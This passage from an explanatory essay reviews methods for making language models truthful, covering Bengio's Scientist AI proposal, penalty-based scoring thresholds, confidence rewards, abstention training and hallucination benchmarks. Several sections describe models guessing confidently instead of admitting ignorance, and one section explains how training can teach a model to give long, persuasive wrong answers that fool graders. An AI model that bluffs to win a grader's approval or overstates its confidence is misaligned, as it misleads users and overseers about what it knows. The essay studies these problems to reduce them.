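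The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from a broad set of initial beliefs and all the records. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is lowest only at this posterior, but they leave its exact form open. The proposal therefore goes further than the other remedies in this section. Like log loss, the objective rewards accurate probabilities, but they are probabilities that a statement is true rather than that a token comes next. Unlike training with a grader, this method doesn't require anyone to tell the model which answers are right, except for the small share of records in factual form.

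A system that worked this way could give a 70% probability that the next forum reply will mention bad luck, and a tiny probability that the mirror will cause bad luck. It would also handle unknown birthdays better than a text predictor, which would probably make up a date. If someone asked whether a woman who appears nowhere in the data was born on 3 July, the system should answer about 0.3%.

Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model. They also rule out any training signal based on what happens after people use its answers, such as whether users liked them, because they worry that such signals could teach a system to influence people. Much of their paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. In use, separate software could withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that releasing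 it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

### The case for its honesty

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and don't depend on the effects they will have. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data.

They prove that one kind of overconfidence becomes vanishingly rare with enough training. At a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior assigns it less than 90%, or makes the corresponding error near zero. Any such failure requires a gap of more than five percentage points. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask, so gaps of this size eventually become rare. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the assumption. In a 2025 talk about the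 same program, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio concluded that with enough data and computing power, such a system might withhold things it knows, but people could trust its confident answers.

Whether those answers would be true also depends on what the network learns "X is true" to mean. It could learn the meaning "educated sources agree on X", a possibility that also makes internal truth directions hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because facts explain more of the data. For example, the shape of the Earth explains both measurements and statements by many people in many languages, so a model that represents it needs fewer separate explanations.

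This argument is persuasive for the shape of the Earth but weaker for claims that have left no trace except in what people wrote. For instance, a medieval king may have spoken the last words attributed to him, or the chroniclers may have copied one another, and both possibilities might explain the surviving text equally well. An ideal reasoner would remain uncertain, but a network that had learned the wrong meaning would report what the chroniclers agree on as fact.

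Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved these points about meaning, and they propose tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim in both forms and check whether the answers stay consistent under paraphrase, translation and negation. When asked after the talk which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that these meanings drift, which he thought unlikely but couldn't completely rule out.

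Another difficulty is that little text outside mathematics and science would have the factual form. Bengio and colleagues reply that the model gets practice with that form whenever it has to consider whether someone's claim is true. This lets the model practice assigning probabilities to everyday claims, but it doesn't show the model which ones are correct.

Attackers could also target the labels. A listener at the talk worried that someone who knew how the rewriting worked could slip falsehoods into the factual category. Bengio answered that LawZero would reserve this category for data known to be true and attribute everything else to a source. That would keep an ordinary web page out of the category, but not a falsified measurement that the developers trusted.

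Critics also argue that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter, according to the introduction to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Bengio.

The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a completed algorithm. They also haven't verified that current training methods would preserve the predictive abilities of ordinary language models. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scale. Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data, which could allow a partial test sooner. Researchers could then ask the model what people say about broken mirrors and, separately, whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

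## Remedies that score answers for truth instead of likeness to text

Suppose someone again pays the folklorist by log loss, but now for predicting which answer about broken mirrors is true. Her best forecast for bad luck drops from 70% to almost zero, even though her beliefs and the scoring rule haven't changed. Developers can make the same change for a language model by giving it questions with known answers and rewarding correct replies.

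The simplest reward is one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A model that gives the true answer with probability r earns r on average, so it does best by giving the true answer every time, however many web pages repeat the superstition. This is the linear score from earlier. It rewards putting all the probability on one answer, which suits a system that has to pick one. But how often the model gives an answer no longer shows how likely that answer is to be right, which may be part of why GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

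### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

This reward works less well for a birthday the model has never seen. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns 0.0027 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

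Developers also use right-or-wrong grading to compare finished models. The same paper found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks it examined gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted and that the model should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

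When GPT-5-mini guessed more often, it answered about 62 more questions out of every 100 but gained only 6 correct answers, so it had been right to decline most of those extra questions.

### The confidence threshold

To discourage guessing, a grader can subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

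p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is more than t confident. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2. That would lower the threshold to two thirds, and a model that was 70% sure would answer when it shouldn't.)

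| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A grader can create the same incentive without penalizing wrong answers by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p, so answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than t.

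No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. They therefore suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric", so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large.

### Four models and a consistency check

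A February 2026 experiment tested this idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compared each model's ordinary answers with those produced by a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the program returned "I don't know".

The first table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The paper gives accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers.

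| Model | Ordinary answers: right / wrong / none | With the consistency check: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by at least a third for all four models, and by about two thirds for three of them. But it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

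The next table shows average scores when the prompt stated the rule.

| Model | No penalty: ordinary / with check | Penalty of 1: ordinary / with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check now helped every model under both rules, and stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's ordinary answers scored 0.22 when the prompt included the penalty and 0.02 when it didn't.

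I think these results support penalties more strongly than they support open rubrics. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score even when the prompt didn't state the rule. Without a penalty, abstaining would have been pointless, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. It isn't surprising that this didn't lower accuracy.

The models were severely overconfident under the larger penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models' ordinary answers scored below zero, even though the prompt stated the rule. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Nobody trained them on these scores, so the experiment shows which methods such scores would favor but not how a model trained on them would behave.

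### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold in advance, developers can train a model to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded it with

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second is the Brier score for the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

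p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability it assigns to that answer being right. That score is p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At p = 60%, the expected score is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

Both terms are necessary. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with log loss would cause a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their method works with other bounded proper scoring rules, but log loss is unbounded.

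This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a grader draws t at random between 0 and 1, submits the model's answer if q is above t, and otherwise abstains for t points. The average score is qc + (1 − q²)/2. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 2qc − q², which is the reward above. Training on stated confidence therefore trains the model for all thresholds at once, and a user can choose one later.

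Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

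| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

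The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had the same calibration error on HotpotQA as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The combined reward nearly eliminated this error with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than the prompt, since asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyze its uncertainty only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

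The gain was smaller on unfamiliar datasets, where the calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and the second model did almost as well. The trained model also sometimes gave several contradictory answers high confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. So either the program has to withhold such answers or the reader has to pay attention to the stated confidence.

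### Training models to abstain

Other researchers reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for an error. By the formula above, this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the fixed threshold and adjusts the reward for abstaining to how often the model answers the question correctly.

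TruthRL samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group of four has three wrong answers and one abstention, which scores 0, the average is −0.75, so training makes abstaining more likely. If the other three answers are correct, the average is 0.75, and training makes abstaining less likely.

This can go wrong on hard questions. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups of responses containing only errors and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining, and that fixed rewards lead to "abstention collapse". If a model abstains in every response to a question, all the responses earn zero and none is above average. Training on that question then does nothing to make the model attempt an answer again, even if further practice would have taught it the right one.

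*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows mathematically how such failures can arise and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The threshold formula identifies the behavior that earns the most reward, but a training method may not find that behavior. The paper's proposed fix is similar to Damani and colleagues' reward, under which the model always answers and states its confidence, so it keeps getting practice at answering.

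The reward for abstaining can also vary by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, estimates how often a model gets each question right without abstaining. Before some adjustments, the reward for abstaining is 1 minus this estimate, so it would be 0.2 for a question the model gets right 80% of the time and 0.9 for one it gets right 10% of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce errors significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

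### Changing the loss on training text

Some researchers have tried to correct log loss itself. In an early attempt, *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), Kang and Hashimoto ignored the examples with the highest loss during training, since many of them are bad references, such as summaries with details that aren't in the article.

Dropping the examples with the highest loss can help with unusual errors but not with popular ones. In the 70/30 example, a model that matches the pages has a higher loss on the true answer than on the popular false one, so this method would remove the true answers first.

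In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) explicitly lowered the probability of wrong answers. They had base models list their most probable answers to questions about mostly obscure subjects, then trained the models to prefer the correct answer to common wrong ones, while also using log loss on the correct answer. On PopQA, a set of such questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. Training on the same facts with log loss alone raised it to 30.0%.

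However, Liu and colleagues appear to have tested the models on their training questions. If so, the result shows that contrasting right and wrong answers helps a model memorize a list of facts, but not that it makes the model more truthful about anything else. The model also got worse on a reasoning test, from 71.8% to 66.1%, and still failed most of the PopQA questions.

### How often current models are wrong

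Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that penalizes errors. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), it has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models answer without a search engine or other tools. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and declining to answer doesn't lower it.

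The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, so GPT-5.5's rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of its answers were false. The table's shares of all questions are calculated from the published figures, with some rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
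| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

The first three models led Artificial Analysis's ranking in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly of the three but had the lowest index score because it guessed so often. Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, answered more questions correctly than any of them. On the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer about three quarters of the time instead of declining to answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the index, slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1.

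Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (November 2026) reported a score of 54 for that model on a revised version of the test. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reported the rate in its title. If both numbers are right and the rate has its usual meaning, the model answered about 56% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and didn't fully answer the other 42%. If the 4.2% is a share of all questions, the split is 58%, 4% and 38%. Either way, the model avoided most errors by not fully answering about two questions in five. Because the test was revised, it is risky to compare this score with the earlier ones.

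Models have still clearly improved. When the test came out in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had an index above zero, and the best scored 13. The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates don't measure how often the same models are wrong in ordinary use.

Benchmarks have also moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main index of model intelligence, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. It also runs a version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, that lets models decline to answer. Developers who want to rank highly now have some reason to reduce guessing, although a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer still favors answering at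 51% confidence.

### When the grader is wrong

In practice, c records whether a grader marks an answer correct, not whether it is correct. If 70% of graders believe that broken mirrors bring bad luck, that answer has a 70% chance of being marked correct. A model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward would do best to give that answer and state 70% confidence. It would be predicting graders' judgments just as a base model predicts web pages, and the graders' mistaken labels would teach it the superstition.

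Shared errors are much worse than random ones. Suppose a grader reverses 10% of her marks at random. An answer that has probability p of being right then gets a good mark with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The answer most likely to be right is still the most likely to be rewarded, so the model learns to give it. But a model that is certain of its answer learns to report 90% confidence, and with a threshold of 90% it never gains by answering.

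Developers can reply that they choose the graders, unlike the people who wrote the web. Programs can check arithmetic, and a careful person with internet access can avoid most popular errors, as one did in Lin and colleagues' test. Training questions also don't have to cover everything, since a model that learns to rely on its best evidence when answers are easy to check may do the same elsewhere. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar datasets offer some support for this, at least for confidence. But if the experts who write the labels share a mistake, grading won't train the model to correct it.

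Graders can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of short wrong answers and 30% of long ones with invented details. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that can't produce the correct answer would score six times as high on average by giving the long wrong answer, so training can make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. Bengio and colleagues refuse to train on people's reactions, which would avoid one source of this pressure.

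Penalties reduce the problem. With a threshold of 75%, the long bluff scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and bluffing has a positive average score only if it fools the grader more than 75% of the time. Graders can also compare just the final answer with a reference, which leaves less room for persuasion. This works for questions about birthdays but not for a long essay, where someone has to judge many claims that no reference covers.

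Even when the grading is perfect, a model that abstains can withhold right answers. On SimpleQA, the consistency check withheld 32 of Grok 4's wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 13 right ones. A very low hallucination rate can also mean that a model hardly answers. The lowest rate on one of Artificial Analysis's lists was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Liu and colleagues object that teaching models to say "I don't know" hides the gaps in their knowledge without filling them and can make the models "lazy".

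The objection is fair when the model could have learned the answer or looked it up. In that case, the model can first decline to answer from memory, and the program can then search for the answer. If no page lists a person's birthday, the model can't learn it or look it up, so "I don't know" is the best answer it can give.
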